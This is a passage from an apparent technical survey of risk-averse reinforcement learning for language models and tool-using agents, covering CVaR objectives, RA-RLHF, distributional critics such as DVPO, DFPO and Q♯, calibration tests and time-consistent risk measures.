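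This can reverse the direction of training. In a group with four careful rollouts, four reckless successes and no data loss, each reckless success gets about +0.15 at both $\beta=-0.3$ and $\beta=-1$, about the same as under Dr. GRPO. Averaged over all possible groups of eight from the half-reckless model, the reckless rollouts' advantages add up to −0.19 at $\beta=-0.3$, so the model becomes more careful. At $\beta=-1$ they add up to +0.21, compared with +0.14 under Dr. GRPO, so the model becomes more reckless, even though the exact gradient points firmly the other way. Making $\beta$ more negative in response to data losses could therefore make them more common.

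Larger groups raise the limit. A denominator taken from earlier rollouts of the same prompt would also raise it, provided the policy hasn't changed much since.

### Risk-averse fine-tuning

Chaudhary and colleagues train directly on the lowest-return completions in each batch. Their method, RA-RLHF, uses one completion per prompt, so it targets pooled risk. Its PPO critic predicts only the mean return.

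Training only on failures from the start would leave the model with few examples of success. RA-RLHF therefore starts from a model already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text, and gradually reduces the share of completions it trains on. In the film-review task, each of 194 training steps generated 128 completions. The first 30 steps used all of them, and the number then fell linearly to 52 ($\alpha=0.4$), where it stayed for the last ten steps. On average, an update used about 73% of the completions, so most of the training was much less risk-averse than $\alpha=0.4$ suggests.

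The toxicity experiments used GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to continue Wikipedia comments from the Jigsaw dataset and web text from RealToxicityPrompts. GPT-J (6 billion parameters) continued film reviews. In the table, "worst prompts" are those whose own text scored badly, and higher rewards are better.

| Task | Test prompts | Ordinary training | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | Worst | 1.69 | 2.06 |
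| Web text, GPT-2 | Worst | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| Web text, GPT-2, one seed | All | 4.29 | 4.58 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J, one seed | Worst | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J, one seed | All | 1.01 | 1.24 |

On the two GPT-2 tasks, the differences on the worst prompts are several times the standard deviation over three training seeds, so RA-RLHF seems to improve average behaviour on difficult prompts. But the average over all prompts also improved. A risk-averse method with the same penalty for moving away from the original model couldn't have achieved a higher mean if ordinary training had found the best policy for the mean reward, so the ordinary runs probably stopped well short of that optimum.

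A test of different risk levels on film reviews supports the same interpretation. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the mean reward on 5,000 test samples from 1.57 to 1.76, whereas a real trade-off between the tail and the mean should eventually lower the mean. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed set of human-written texts, rose from 46.3 to 48.6. Training on the lowest returns may simply change the model more, and concentrate those changes on prompts where the reward can still increase.

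### One model for many risk levels

RA-RLHF needs a new training run for every $\alpha$. Liu and colleagues instead give one model the risk level as an input. Their default version adds five sets of adjustments to the model's attention weights, and a small network converts $\alpha$ into a mixture of the five. For Pythia-70M, the model in their main experiments, this added about 1% to the parameter count and 8% to the training time.

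They also replace the selection of the worst completions with a gradient from the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula. A second network predicts a threshold $\eta$ for each prompt and risk level. After sampling several responses to the prompt, the trainer gives each response the weight

$$\eta-\frac1\alpha(\eta-G)_+,$$

where $G$ is the response's reward minus the penalty for moving away from the original model. The first $\eta$ acts as a baseline and cancels on average, which leaves the weights of the standard CVaR gradient with $\eta$ in place of the VaR. Apart from a constant factor, the threshold update is QR-DQN's quantile update at level $\alpha$.

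A learned threshold has a clear advantage in small groups. At $\alpha=0.05$, the standard CVaR formula gives a zero gradient for any group of eight. With a learned threshold of 1, a data loss has a shortfall of 11 and contributes −220 to its weight. However, the method then depends on the threshold network. Liu and colleagues prove only that training converges to a stationary point, which doesn't rule out a reckless policy whose threshold has adapted to the policy's returns.

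They trained the steerable model at levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. For comparison, they trained separate models at each level, some with the new gradient and some with RA-RLHF. The new gradient gave a higher CVaR than RA-RLHF's hard selection in most cases, and the steerable model's CVaR was slightly lower than both.

The next table shows CVaR at two levels that were not used to train the steerable model. The harm scores come from a model that rates how harmful a response is, and the film scores come from a sentiment classifier. Higher scores are better for both.

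| Model | Harm, $\alpha=0.2$ | Harm, $\alpha=0.8$ | Film, $\alpha=0.2$ | Film, $\alpha=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One steerable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| RA-RLHF trained at the tested level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| RA-RLHF trained at 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| RA-RLHF trained at 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

The steerable model performs almost as well as separate models trained for each risk level. Its lead over choosing the best of the five RA-RLHF models is much less certain, since the gaps are smaller than one standard deviation over the five seeds (about 0.2 for harm and 0.2 to 0.25 for film reviews). Its main benefit is that the operator stores one model instead of five. Writing the desired risk level into the prompt of an untrained model worked badly, with a harm score of only 0.98 at $\alpha=0.2$.

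On harm, the most cautious RA-RLHF model is within 0.1 of the best score at both evaluation levels, so the training level doesn't need to be chosen to match the evaluation level. This model beats the one trained at 0.9 even at $\alpha=0.8$, where CVaR is close to the mean. Caution apparently doesn't lower scores on this benchmark, which again suggests that the cautious runs were better optimised. The film reviews look more like a trade-off. The model trained at 0.9 does better at $\alpha=0.8$ and much worse at 0.2, although only the second gap is large compared with the noise.

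Liu and colleagues also used another language model, Gemma 4 31B, to compare responses for safety. RA-RLHF models trained at the tested level won 52% to 56% of harm comparisons against the steerable model. This makes it less likely that the results come only from exploiting the original scoring model, but a win rate is weak evidence about the worst responses.

They acknowledge that they did no human evaluation and offer no procedure for choosing $\alpha$, and they know of none that is generally accepted. They also warn that someone could misuse the control to make a model less cautious, and recommend that operators restrict it to a tested range. Their own experiments go no lower than $\alpha = 0.1$, so even the strictest setting covers the worst tenth of responses. A failure with a probability of one in a thousand accounts for only 1% of that tail's probability.

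### A better tail or a better average

CVaR on held-out prompts can rise without any reduction in risk-taking. Adding a constant to every return raises the mean and the CVaR by the same amount and leaves their spread unchanged. A CVaR pooled across prompts also rises when typical answers to the hardest prompts improve, which could explain RA-RLHF's results on the worst prompts. RiskPO's benchmark scores don't show whether risk-taking fell either.

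A convincing test would generate many responses to each held-out prompt and compute CVaR for each prompt separately. It would then compare the risk-averse model with an ordinary one that has the same average reward and has moved equally far from the original model. The film-review experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closest of those above, because the same ordinary-looking policy does well near the mean and badly in the tail. Even there, the gap within individual prompts matters more than the total gap.

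Reporting the mean and the tail separately is useful even without such a test. *BCPPO* (2026) did so for 175 policies trained on simulated control tasks with a limit on cost. Eighteen of them kept the average cost within the limit while the CVaR of the cost exceeded it, so they would have appeared safe if only the average had been reported.

### Agents that use tools

The case for risk aversion is strongest for agents, but the closest work from 2026 addresses only parts of the problem. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses GRPO to train language models to use tools safely over several steps, with a reward for the whole episode that covers safe actions and appropriate refusals. The training still maximizes expected reward, so it isn't risk-averse.

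Ma, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk*, train a web agent with a CVaR term and limits on requests, delays and failure costs. Their agent is a small actor-critic network that reads numerical features of a page, not a language model. They report a failure rate of 12.5% with the CVaR term, 14.4% with a simpler failure constraint and 18.2% without any constraint.

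This is weak evidence about the tail, because a failure rate is an average and the paper gives no CVaR for the trained agents. The failure penalty was also higher with CVaR (2.0–3.5) than without constraints (1.0–1.5), so the CVaR term may not explain the improvement. The joint objective as printed adds the reward, the costs and the tail loss with the same sign, which can't be right whether one maximises or minimises it.

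*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) limits tail risk in language-model agents at run time, without training the agent. Before the agent takes a step, the system samples several possible outputs for the proposed action. It assigns each a safety cost, using fixed rules and a second model's judgement, and computes a spectral risk measure that gives the most weight to the highest costs. The result must not exceed what remains of a budget for the whole task, so a risky early step leaves less for later ones.

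With Llama 3 70B as the agent, the system reduced the success rate of one class of attacks from 87.75% to 43.50%, and of another from 45.50% to 13.95%. These figures are averages over attack attempts, and they measure resistance to an adversary more than the agent's own rare mistakes. As with a small training group, the risk estimate also leaves out any disaster missing from the sampled outputs, so the action can pass the check.

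## Distributional critics for language models

A distributional critic might predict a disaster that is missing from the current samples, because it can learn from earlier episodes which prefixes tend to end badly. Researchers have built at least five distributional critics for language models since 2025. Most are meant to improve reasoning or resist noisy rewards, not to avoid rare harm, and the policy update often uses only the mean of the predicted distribution.

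### Q♯ and the returns of the reference policy

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, leave the language model's weights unchanged and train a second network to guide its choice of tokens. The goal is to maximise the average reward minus $\eta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the guided policy moves from the original model (the reference policy). Text generation has deterministic transitions, and this gives the best achievable value at a prefix $s$ a simple form:

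$$V^*(s) = \eta\,\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{R/\eta}\mid s\big].$$

It follows from a recursion over prefixes. At each prefix, $e^{V^*/\eta}$ equals the average of its values one token later, with that token sampled from the reference policy. Applying this repeatedly until the response ends gives the average of $e^{R/\eta}$ over complete responses sampled from the reference policy.

The right-hand side is the entropic risk of the reference policy's return at $\beta = 1/\eta$. The objective is still an ordinary mean with a penalty, even though a positive $\beta$ normally means risk-seeking. Good outcomes get extra weight because the guided policy can choose the tokens that lead to them. At each step, it multiplies the reference probability of a token by the average of $e^{Z/\eta}$, where $Z$ is the reference policy's return after that token.

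The network therefore needs to learn only the reference policy's return distribution. In each training episode, the guided policy writes the beginning, the reference policy takes over at a random point, and the final return becomes a training target for the prefixes after the switch. This is supervised learning on a fixed target, without bootstrapping. Letting the guided policy write the beginning keeps the network accurate on the prefixes that guidance produces. The same network works for a range of $\eta$, since $\eta$ is used only when the network guides the model.

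Suppose the reference policy acts recklessly half the time, and every data loss results from tokens that the model itself writes later. At $\eta=1$, perfect guidance reduces data loss from 1% of episodes to about one in five million, because a response that loses data has weight $e^{-10}$. The guided policy still takes the reckless route in 57% of episodes, but it almost always avoids the damaging command.

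This changes if a random tool fault causes the loss. The formula no longer gives the optimum, because it assumes deterministic transitions and the guided policy can't control the tool's output. That assumption is dangerous for agents with unreliable tools, though harmless for mathematics. The guided policy still takes the reckless route 57% of the time, and 2% of those episodes still lose data. If losing data returned −1,000, the optimal policy would almost never take that route, yet the formula would still give 57%, since $e^{-1000}$ and $e^{-10}$ are both practically zero.

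For 0/1 rewards, the network outputs only the success probability $p$. Zhou and colleagues compare Q♯ with two earlier methods, CD and VAS, that guide the model with the reference policy's mean return. Suppose two tokens lead to success with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, and $\eta=0.1$. Exponentiating the mean gives the better token 55 times the weight of the other, while the correct weight, $1-p+pe^{1/\eta}$, is only 5 times as large for the better token. On GSM8K, Q♯ had higher accuracy and a smaller KL divergence than the earlier methods. The correct formula and the way Q♯ collects data probably both contribute to this.

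Another test used a graph with several paths leading out from a central node, where the model must write the path to a given goal. Pretraining teaches the model a shortcut of picking the first step at random and following that path. Q♯ came close to perfect accuracy, while REINFORCE did no better than the shortcut. CD performed about as well as Q♯, so this task doesn't show an advantage from learning a distribution. In a more practical result, a value network with 1 billion parameters could improve a 70-billion-parameter model.

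Q♯'s network predicts the distribution of returns when the reference policy finishes the response, so a CVaR computed from that prediction measures the reference policy's risk, not the guided policy's. The exponential average used for guidance also gives very low returns almost no weight, so guidance can work well even if the predicted lower tail is inaccurate.

### DVPO: quantiles inside PPO

Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *DVPO*, replace PPO's critic with several small quantile networks on top of a shared language model. Each predicts a set of quantiles at every token, and DVPO averages the predictions across networks. It then computes an advantage separately for each quantile. With $\theta_{t,j}$ for the $j$-th predicted quantile at token $t$, the recursion is

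$$A_{t,j} = r_t + \gamma\,\theta_{t+1,j} - \theta_{t,j} + \gamma\lambda\,A_{t+1,j}.$$

The policy update uses the average of $A_{t,j}$ over $j$. Every operation in the recursion is linear, so this average equals the advantage that PPO would compute from the mean of the predicted quantiles. The shape of the distribution therefore affects the policy only if it changes the critic's mean predictions.

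The critic's training targets are $\theta_{t,j}+A_{t,j}$. At $\lambda=1$ without discounting, the predictions cancel and the target for every quantile is the final return, which is correct quantile regression. At $\lambda=0$, the target for a quantile is the reward plus the same quantile at the next prefix, and the result can be wrong even with unlimited data. Suppose each of two turns has a 4% chance of losing data. The chance of a loss over both turns is 7.8%, so the 0.05 quantile of the return is −10. Before the second turn, the 0.05 quantile is 1, because the remaining chance of a loss is 4%. Before the first turn, 96% of the targets are therefore 1, so the estimate settles at 1 instead of −10. QR-DQN avoids this error by comparing each quantile with all the quantiles at the next state. Values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 mix the two kinds of target.

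DVPO adds several losses that shape the tails. One penalises a predicted lower tail that is wider than the target's, and another penalises an upper tail that is narrower. Zhu and colleagues intend the narrow lower tail to suppress noisy penalties and the wide upper tail to preserve exploration. Other losses match the average of each tail to its target, give low quantiles more weight, or penalise a predicted mean below the target mean.

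At $\lambda=1$, all targets in the loss that matches tail averages are the same sampled return, and a squared error against sampled returns is smallest at their mean. For the reckless policy, this loss alone would move the predicted average of the worst tenth of outcomes to 0.78, although those outcomes average −1.2. The quantile loss moves the prediction in the opposite direction, so the final prediction would fall between these values and understate how bad the tail is.

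### Contracting a tail doesn't reduce risk

Shrinking the predicted lower tail makes sense when the low returns are grading errors. If a faulty grader gives a good response −10, a critic that largely ignores the score keeps its predictions close to the response's real quality. But the critic would also largely ignore a −10 given to an agent that really had destroyed a database, because the two scores are identical.

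In the second case, contraction doesn't make the policy avoid the loss. At $\lambda=1$, the critic's mean is only a baseline, so changing it doesn't change the expected gradient. At $\lambda=0$, the critic's prediction for the next prefix replaces the return, and contraction can increase risk-taking. For example, suppose the correct predictions after a reckless and a careful choice are 0.78 and 0.70. If contraction removes the loss from the reckless prediction, that prediction rises to 1 and the gap grows from 0.08 to 0.30. The gap would still be 0.30 if losing data returned −1,000.

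A risk-averse policy instead needs a critic that predicts bad outcomes as accurately as possible and an objective that gives them extra weight. DVPO calls one of its losses CVaR, but the name can mislead because that loss trains the critic's predictions and the policy still maximises a mean.

Some grading errors don't appear in the tails of the return distribution. The mathematics and science experiments in the group's later paper produced noisy rewards by having the starting model answer each question several times and using the most common answer as the label. If that answer is wrong, the checker rejects every correct response to the question, so there is no outlying return for the critic to ignore.

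### DFPO: a flow that may reduce to the mean

The follow-up *DFPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) replaces separate quantile outputs with a flow, a network that turns random noise into predicted returns. Training draws a noise value $x_0$ and a target return $x_1$, picks a point between them, $z_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$, and trains the network to predict the velocity $x_1-x_0$ at that point. To predict returns, DFPO moves 50 noise values along the learned velocities. Further losses keep the paths smooth and shape the tails as in DVPO.

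DFPO also subtracts one return distribution from another by subtracting their sorted quantiles element by element. This gives the distribution of the difference only if both returns rise and fall together. Suppose the returns at two successive prefixes are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, so each has quantiles 0, 0, 1, 1. Subtracting these gives 0 at every quantile. If the returns were independent, the difference would be −1 or 1 with probability 1/4 each, and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0 in both cases, so an advantage averaged over quantiles is still correct, but a tail computed from the "distributional advantage" would have no clear meaning.

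The number of steps from noise to return matters more. DFPO worked best with a single step, averaging 40.25% accuracy after training on science questions, compared with 38.26% for five steps, 38.37% for ten and 39.53% for 20. At the start of a path, the network's input is pure noise, which carries no information about which return it will be paired with. The best prediction of the velocity is then $\mathbb{E}[x_1\mid s]-x_0$, so one full step from any noise value $x_0$ ends at the mean return, $\mathbb{E}[x_1\mid s]$, unless the extra losses prevent it. Zhu and colleagues describe one-step inference as an approximation of a global expectation. DFPO's best configuration may therefore be close to an ordinary critic trained by an unusual method.

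Flows can also estimate tails poorly even with many steps. *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared critics on a small risk-sensitive task with six random seeds. A flow trained on randomly paired noise and returns never found the best policy, and its tail error was about 48 to 49 whether it used 2 steps or 32. Pairing low noise with low returns reduced the error to about 8, and five of the six runs found the best policy. C51 had an error of 1.3 and found the best policy in all six runs. DFPO's main loss appears to use random pairs too.

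### Results under noisy rewards

Both papers by Zhu and colleagues train models based on Qwen3-8B. The dialogue task uses a learned reward model, and the other tasks use the majority-vote labels. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The second column covers three science and four mathematics benchmarks, although training used only science questions.

| Method | Dialogue, *DVPO* | Science training | Dialogue after 1,000 steps, *DFPO* |
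|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 86.26 | 34.64 | 86.26 |
| GRPO | 28.75 | 35.77 | 27.82 |
| PPO | 85.20 | 37.34 | 61.55 |
| Reinforce++ | 83.85 | 37.72 | 81.15 |
| DVPO | 86.79 | 39.63 | – |
| DFPO | – | 40.25 | 87.31 |

On dialogue, DVPO and DFPO mainly avoided collapse. GRPO lost most of the baseline model's ability. DVPO ended only half a point above the baseline and DFPO about one point above it, so reinforcement learning with the reward model added little to what the model could do before it.

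In the science experiment, nearly all of the gain came from mathematics. DFPO raised the average on the three science benchmarks only from 2.96% to 4.21%. One of them, GPQA, is normally a multiple-choice test with four options, so accuracies of 2% to 5% suggest an unusual format or a scoring problem.

DFPO's ablation adds one component at a time to the baseline model. With a plain distributional loss, the average was 36.63%, lower than the 37.34% for PPO with an ordinary critic. Flow matching raised the average to 38.32%. The loss aimed at conditional risk added 0.03 points, the tail-shape loss 0.47, and the loss for smooth, consistent paths 0.96. The risk-related parts therefore contributed little.

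### DisPPO and DistRLVR

*DisPPO* (2026) also trains a quantile critic within PPO, because one partial answer may lead to very different outcomes. The paper reports improvements on mathematics, database queries, multi-step tool use and training from human preferences. The method adds little overhead during training and none at inference. The critic's quantiles can hold more information than a success probability when rewards are preference scores, which can take many values, but not when a checker marks mathematics answers pass or fail.

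Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Beyond Scalar Critics*, combine a categorical and a quantile critic in DistRLVR. To stabilise learning when the only reward comes at the end, they vary the critic's targets using a technique they call sample replacement. DistRLVR then reshapes the advantages to amplify the tails that it treats as informative, so the policy update uses more than the mean. They report a 24.1% overall improvement over PPO on mathematics and better pass@$k$.

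The stated motivation for the method is that near-binary rewards often give long-tailed returns. But when rewards are exactly 0 or 1, reshaping the tails only amounts to choosing weights that depend on $p$ and the outcome. MaxRL and RS-GRPO show that such weights can help without a critic. The 24.1% figure comes from comparing the full method with PPO, so it doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of better critic training.

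### The HL-Gauss control

*Start Classifying* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the control that the other papers need, because its method, HL-Gauss PPO, changes only how the critic learns. The critic assigns probabilities to 101 bins, and its training target is a narrow bell curve around the observed return, spread over neighbouring bins. PPO then receives only the mean of the predicted distribution.

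They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 0/1 rewards and tested it on five sets of competition problems, with 256 attempts per problem. In the table, avg@256 is the average accuracy over these attempts, and all figures are in percent. The one-hot critic puts each target in a single bin, and the two-hot critic splits it between two neighbouring bins.

| Method | avg@256 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.62 | 40.74 |
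| DAPO | 16.00 | 42.34 |
| PPO, squared error | 15.88 | 38.48 |
| PPO, two-bin Bernoulli | 15.50 | 45.67 |
| PPO, one-hot | 14.86 | 43.55 |
| PPO, two-hot | 17.55 | 45.00 |
| PPO, HL-Gauss | 18.74 | 48.06 |

HL-Gauss improved on the ordinary critic by 2.86 points in average accuracy and 9.58 points in pass@256. With both critics, the policy received one predicted mean per prefix. The two-bin critic, which predicts only the probability of success, achieved three quarters of the gain in pass@256 but none of the gain in average accuracy.

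The benefit extended to Qwen3-4B-Base, where average accuracy rose from 15.33% to 17.18%, and to questions that require a search tool, where it rose from 44.91% to 47.13%. The critic's predictions also became more accurate. *Start Classifying* compared predictions at prefixes of AIME 2024 problems with the success rate of 256 fresh continuations. The Brier score, a squared error for probabilities, was 19.4% lower with HL-Gauss. The difference was largest where success was possible but less likely than not. In those cases, HL-Gauss scored 0.121 and the ordinary critic scored 0.296.

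The ordinary critic overestimated success on such prefixes, so failures got large negative advantages and successes got small positive ones. On AIME 2024, these averaged −0.60 and +0.23, compared with about ±0.46 for HL-Gauss. An accurate critic's advantages average to zero over all rollouts, so the averages for successes and failures are equal in size only if about half the rollouts succeed. The comparison with fresh continuations is therefore stronger evidence of accuracy than the symmetry of HL-Gauss's advantages.

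The reason for the gain is uncertain. The one-hot critic also has 101 outputs, so a larger output layer alone doesn't explain it. Smoothing may make optimisation easier by discouraging extreme predictions. Some of the difference may also be noise. If the targets are final results of 0 or 1, the one-hot and two-hot critics are trained on nearly the same targets, yet their average accuracies differ by 2.69 points, almost as much as HL-Gauss gained over PPO. Four of the five test sets also appear to have only 30 problems each, so solving one more problem raises pass@256 on that set by 3.3 points.

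Even so, the experiment weakens the case for attributing gains elsewhere to distributional information. After science training, DVPO beat PPO by 2.29 points and DFPO beat it by 2.91. Those are different benchmarks, but changing the critic's loss can evidently produce gains of this size. To show that the distribution matters, an experiment would have to use the same critic to train two policies, one with the critic's mean and the other with a risk measure. It would also need rewards with more than two values, and it would have to report the tail of the returns as well as accuracy.

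### What a critic adds to a group

A critic trains on the same rollouts that make up the groups, but it can combine evidence from many prompts. If the reckless policy loses data in 2% of rollouts on every prompt, a step with 128 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt has about 20 rollouts with data loss out of 1,024, while 85% of the groups have none. A critic could learn that writing to a database without a backup sometimes ends in data loss, and predict the danger for prompts whose own groups had no failures.

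This works only if disasters share recognisable precursors. If just one prompt carries the hazard, and nothing in its prefixes resembles past failures, the critic has no more evidence than that prompt's group provides, so its predicted tail is an extrapolation. The critic may also generalise too far and predict danger for every database command, including safe ones.

The larger potential advantage is at intermediate prefixes. A reckless rollout that gets lucky returns 1 and counts as a success in its group. An accurate distributional critic would predict a CVaR at 0.05 of −3.4 right after the reckless choice, compared with 0.70 after the careful one. A trainer could use this difference to penalise every reckless rollout, instead of only the one in fifty that loses data. The signal would be far less noisy, but it would depend entirely on the critic's prediction. DVPO doesn't use its critic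 this way, since it averages the quantiles before using them to update the policy.

If the penalty depends on a tail predicted by the critic, the critic's errors change the objective as well as adding noise. A safer compromise, used in risk-conditioned fine-tuning, is to take only the CVaR threshold from the critic and calculate shortfalls from the actual returns. Training then responds only to low returns that actually occur, and a wrong threshold can still favour the wrong policy.

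A sampled group can supply quantiles without a critic. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the group mean in GRPO and DAPO with a quantile at level $K$. With 0/1 rewards, the quantile is 0 when the success rate is at most $1-K$, so only successes get a non-zero advantage. Above that rate, the quantile is 1, so only failures do. Wu and colleagues use this to keep the variety of the policy's outputs from collapsing or exploding. In a large group, the quantile is nearly constant and acts as an ordinary baseline, so the method does not make the objective risk-averse.

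### Checking a predicted tail

A trainer who relies on a predicted tail should test it on fresh rollouts from a frozen policy. The usual measure is coverage, the share of actual returns that fall inside a predicted interval. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) measured coverage for language models that predict numbers. After the variance was adjusted, the coverage error of 90% intervals was 0.03 with a distribution-aware reward, 0.15 with supervised fine-tuning and 0.42 with a squared-error reward. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports coverage after subtracting the predicted and actual means, because an error in the mean can hide whether the predicted shape is right.

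Coverage of a central interval doesn't test the tail. A critic trained without examples of data loss predicts a return of 1 for the reckless policy, and its central 80% interval contains 98% of the returns. The interval looks too cautious, even though the critic misses data loss, the outcome that matters most.

A better check compares the predicted probability of a return below some threshold with the observed frequency. If a failure occurs once in a thousand episodes, 256 continuations from one prefix have a 77% chance of missing it, so an evaluator can instead pool evidence by running one continuation from each of 10,000 held-out prefixes and adding up the predicted probabilities. If the critic predicts 20 failures and 60 occur, it underestimates the probability of failure. The evaluator should repeat the comparison separately for prefixes that the critic rates as safe and as dangerous,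 because a correct total can hide underestimates in one group and overestimates in the other.

CVaR needs its own test, such as averaging $\eta-(\eta-R)_+/\alpha$ over fresh returns, where $\eta$ is the predicted threshold. By the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula, a wrong threshold can bias this estimate downward but not upward. For the critic that predicts a return of 1 with certainty, the test at $\alpha=0.05$ gives −3.4 on average, compared with a predicted CVaR of 1. The sample must still be large enough to include data losses.

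These tests check each prediction separately, but a risk-averse learner uses the difference between two actions. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) tests such differences in agents trained on small video games. Its measure is the average distance between the predicted quantiles of the two best actions, minus the difference between their means. The result is zero when one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile. It is 0.43 for the careful and the reckless policy, so a cautious learner and a mean-maximising learner may choose differently.

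Prasad then restarted the games from saved states, ran 2,000 rollouts for each of the two actions, and compared the actual return distributions. Among the 2% of states where QR-DQN predicted the largest trade-offs, the rollouts refuted 84% of the predictions in two games and 66% in a third. The rollouts confirmed none of the 735 predictions he tested across all states. Predicted and actual trade-offs were almost uncorrelated, and neither averaging several critics nor recalibrating them solved the problem.

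The same test gave very different results in a corridor where the agent chose between a fixed reward and a coin flip with the same mean. Rollouts confirmed 97% of the predictions, and the critic's CVaR identified the safer action almost every time. So a distributional critic can learn risk that is common and visible in the state. The video games apparently contained little real trade-off, but the critics predicted one anyway. Neither setting resembles a language model facing a rare, hidden hazard, which is probably harder to learn than a coin flip.

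Two mistakes nearly misled Prasad, and both could affect tests of agents. First, copying the simulator also copied its random-number generator, so every supposedly random rollout had the same future and all predicted risk looked false. In an agent simulator, an evaluator would need to draw new tool faults for each restart. Second, with only 200 rollouts per action, sampling noise created apparent trade-offs, and two thirds of the predictions passed a fixed cut-off. Prasad corrected this by measuring how much two samples from the same action would differ.

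### Harms the environment cannot produce

All these checks compare the critic with returns from the training environment, so they can't reveal harms that the environment doesn't simulate or that its grader doesn't score. For example, an agent might complete a task by emailing a customer list to the wrong address. If the simulator has no outside recipients and the grader compares only database fields, the episode returns 1. A group of a thousand such rollouts would all return 1, and a perfectly calibrated critic would predict 1.

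Importance sampling and a smaller $\alpha$ don't help either, because the missing harm has zero probability in the return distribution. The designer has to add the harm to the environment and its reward, or prevent it by other means, such as denying the agent permission to send email. Once the simulator has outside recipients and the grader penalises the leak, a leak produces a low return that can appear in a sampled group and that a critic can learn to predict.

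## Risk over many turns: static and time-consistent measures

A static risk measure applies once, at the prompt, to the total return of the episode. When an agent works over many turns, its developer can also measure risk again at every turn, considering only what may still happen. The two approaches can lead to different actions even when the agent knows every probability.

### A plan that changes after a good first turn

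Suppose the first turn of a task fails with probability 0.25, which ends the episode with a return of 0. If it succeeds, the agent can choose between a guaranteed return of 3 and a gamble that returns 1 with probability 1/3 and 10 with probability 2/3. The operator wants the highest CVaR at 0.5, which is the average return over the worst half of outcomes.

At the start, the plan to take 3 scores 1.5, because the worst half of its episodes consists of the 25% that fail and another 25% that return 3. The plan to gamble scores 0.5, because its worst half consists of the 25% that fail and the 25% that return 1. Taking 3 is therefore the better plan. Now suppose the first turn succeeds and the agent computes CVaR at 0.5 again. Taking 3 scores 3. The worst half of the gamble's outcomes now contains the return of 1, with probability 1/3, and some of the returns of 10, with probability 1/6, so the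 gamble scores $(1/3 + 10/6)/0.5 = 4$. The agent now prefers the gamble, even though the original plan already accounted for the first turn succeeding.

A risk measure is time consistent if the plan it ranks best at the start still ranks best at later turns. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) describes the most troubling kind of violation, in which one option looks riskier than another in every possible state tomorrow but safer today. The example comes close to this, because the measure ranks the gamble worse at the start, even though it ranks the two plans equally after a failed first turn and the gamble better after a success.

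The failed episodes cause the reversal. At the start they fill half of the tail, so the other half contains only the worst third of the episodes with a successful first turn, and in that third the gamble always returns 1. After a success, failure is no longer possible, so the tail also includes some of the gamble's good outcomes.

Whether the agent should stick to its plan depends on who bears the risk. An operator who runs thousands of episodes still bears the failures from the other episodes, and the worst half of their returns will be better if the agent always takes 3. Someone who runs the task once has less reason to care about a failure that didn't happen.

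A policy trained on the static measure never replans, so it can carry out the original plan. With the CVaR threshold at 3, a lost gamble falls short by 2 and taking 3 doesn't fall short, so the gradient favours taking 3. The reversal appears when something recomputes the risk mid-episode. For example, a trainer might restart rollouts from a snapshot taken after the first turn and compute CVaR at 0.5 for the new group, which would reinforce the gamble. An agent that chooses each action by its critic's predicted CVaR would also gamble.

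Moghimi and Ku tested this second case on a simulated trading task. At $\alpha=0.5$, an agent that applied CVaR at every step reached a CVaR of 0.14 for the whole episode, against 0.27 for their method, which optimises the static measure. The standard deviations over training seeds were 0.04 and 0.03. Applying CVaR at every step doesn't always hurt the tail, however. At $\alpha=0.2$, the step-by-step agent had a slightly better tail (−0.17 against −0.21) but a lower average return (0.40 against 0.56).

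### Measuring risk turn by turn

A nested risk measure avoids the reversal by building later evaluations into earlier ones. Let $r_t$ be the reward at turn $t$ of an episode with $T$ turns. Starting from the end, where $V_{T+1}=0$, the value before each turn is

$$V_t = \rho\big(r_t + V_{t+1}\big),$$

where $\rho$ is an ordinary risk measure, such as CVaR, applied to everything random in that turn. If $\rho$ is the mean, this is the usual Bellman equation. The recursion is time consistent because improving the value after every outcome of a turn can never lower the value before it. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, cite a converse result. If a measure is time consistent and meets a few basic conditions, such as never falling when rewards improve, it must have this recursive form.

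In the example, the gamble has a value of 4 after a good first turn. Before that turn, the agent faces a value of 0 with probability 0.25 and 4 with probability 0.75, so gambling has a nested CVaR of 2 at level 0.5. Taking 3 instead has a nested CVaR of 1.5. The agent therefore plans from the start to gamble, and later does so. Its behavior is time-consistent, but the worst half of its episodes averages 0.5, compared with 1.5 if it had taken 3.

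Nested measures can be excessively cautious over many turns, as their reputation suggests. Suppose each of ten independent turns has a 0.1 chance of losing 1. At $\alpha=0.1$, the worst tenth of outcomes on each turn are all losses, so each turn has a value of −1 and the nested total is −10. The chance of actually losing 10 is one in ten billion. The static CVaR of the total is about −2.85, since the worst tenth of episodes mostly have two or three losses. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) gives an example in which optimizing nested CVaR at 0.1 means accepting a guaranteed loss of 4 to avoid a very small chance of losing 5.

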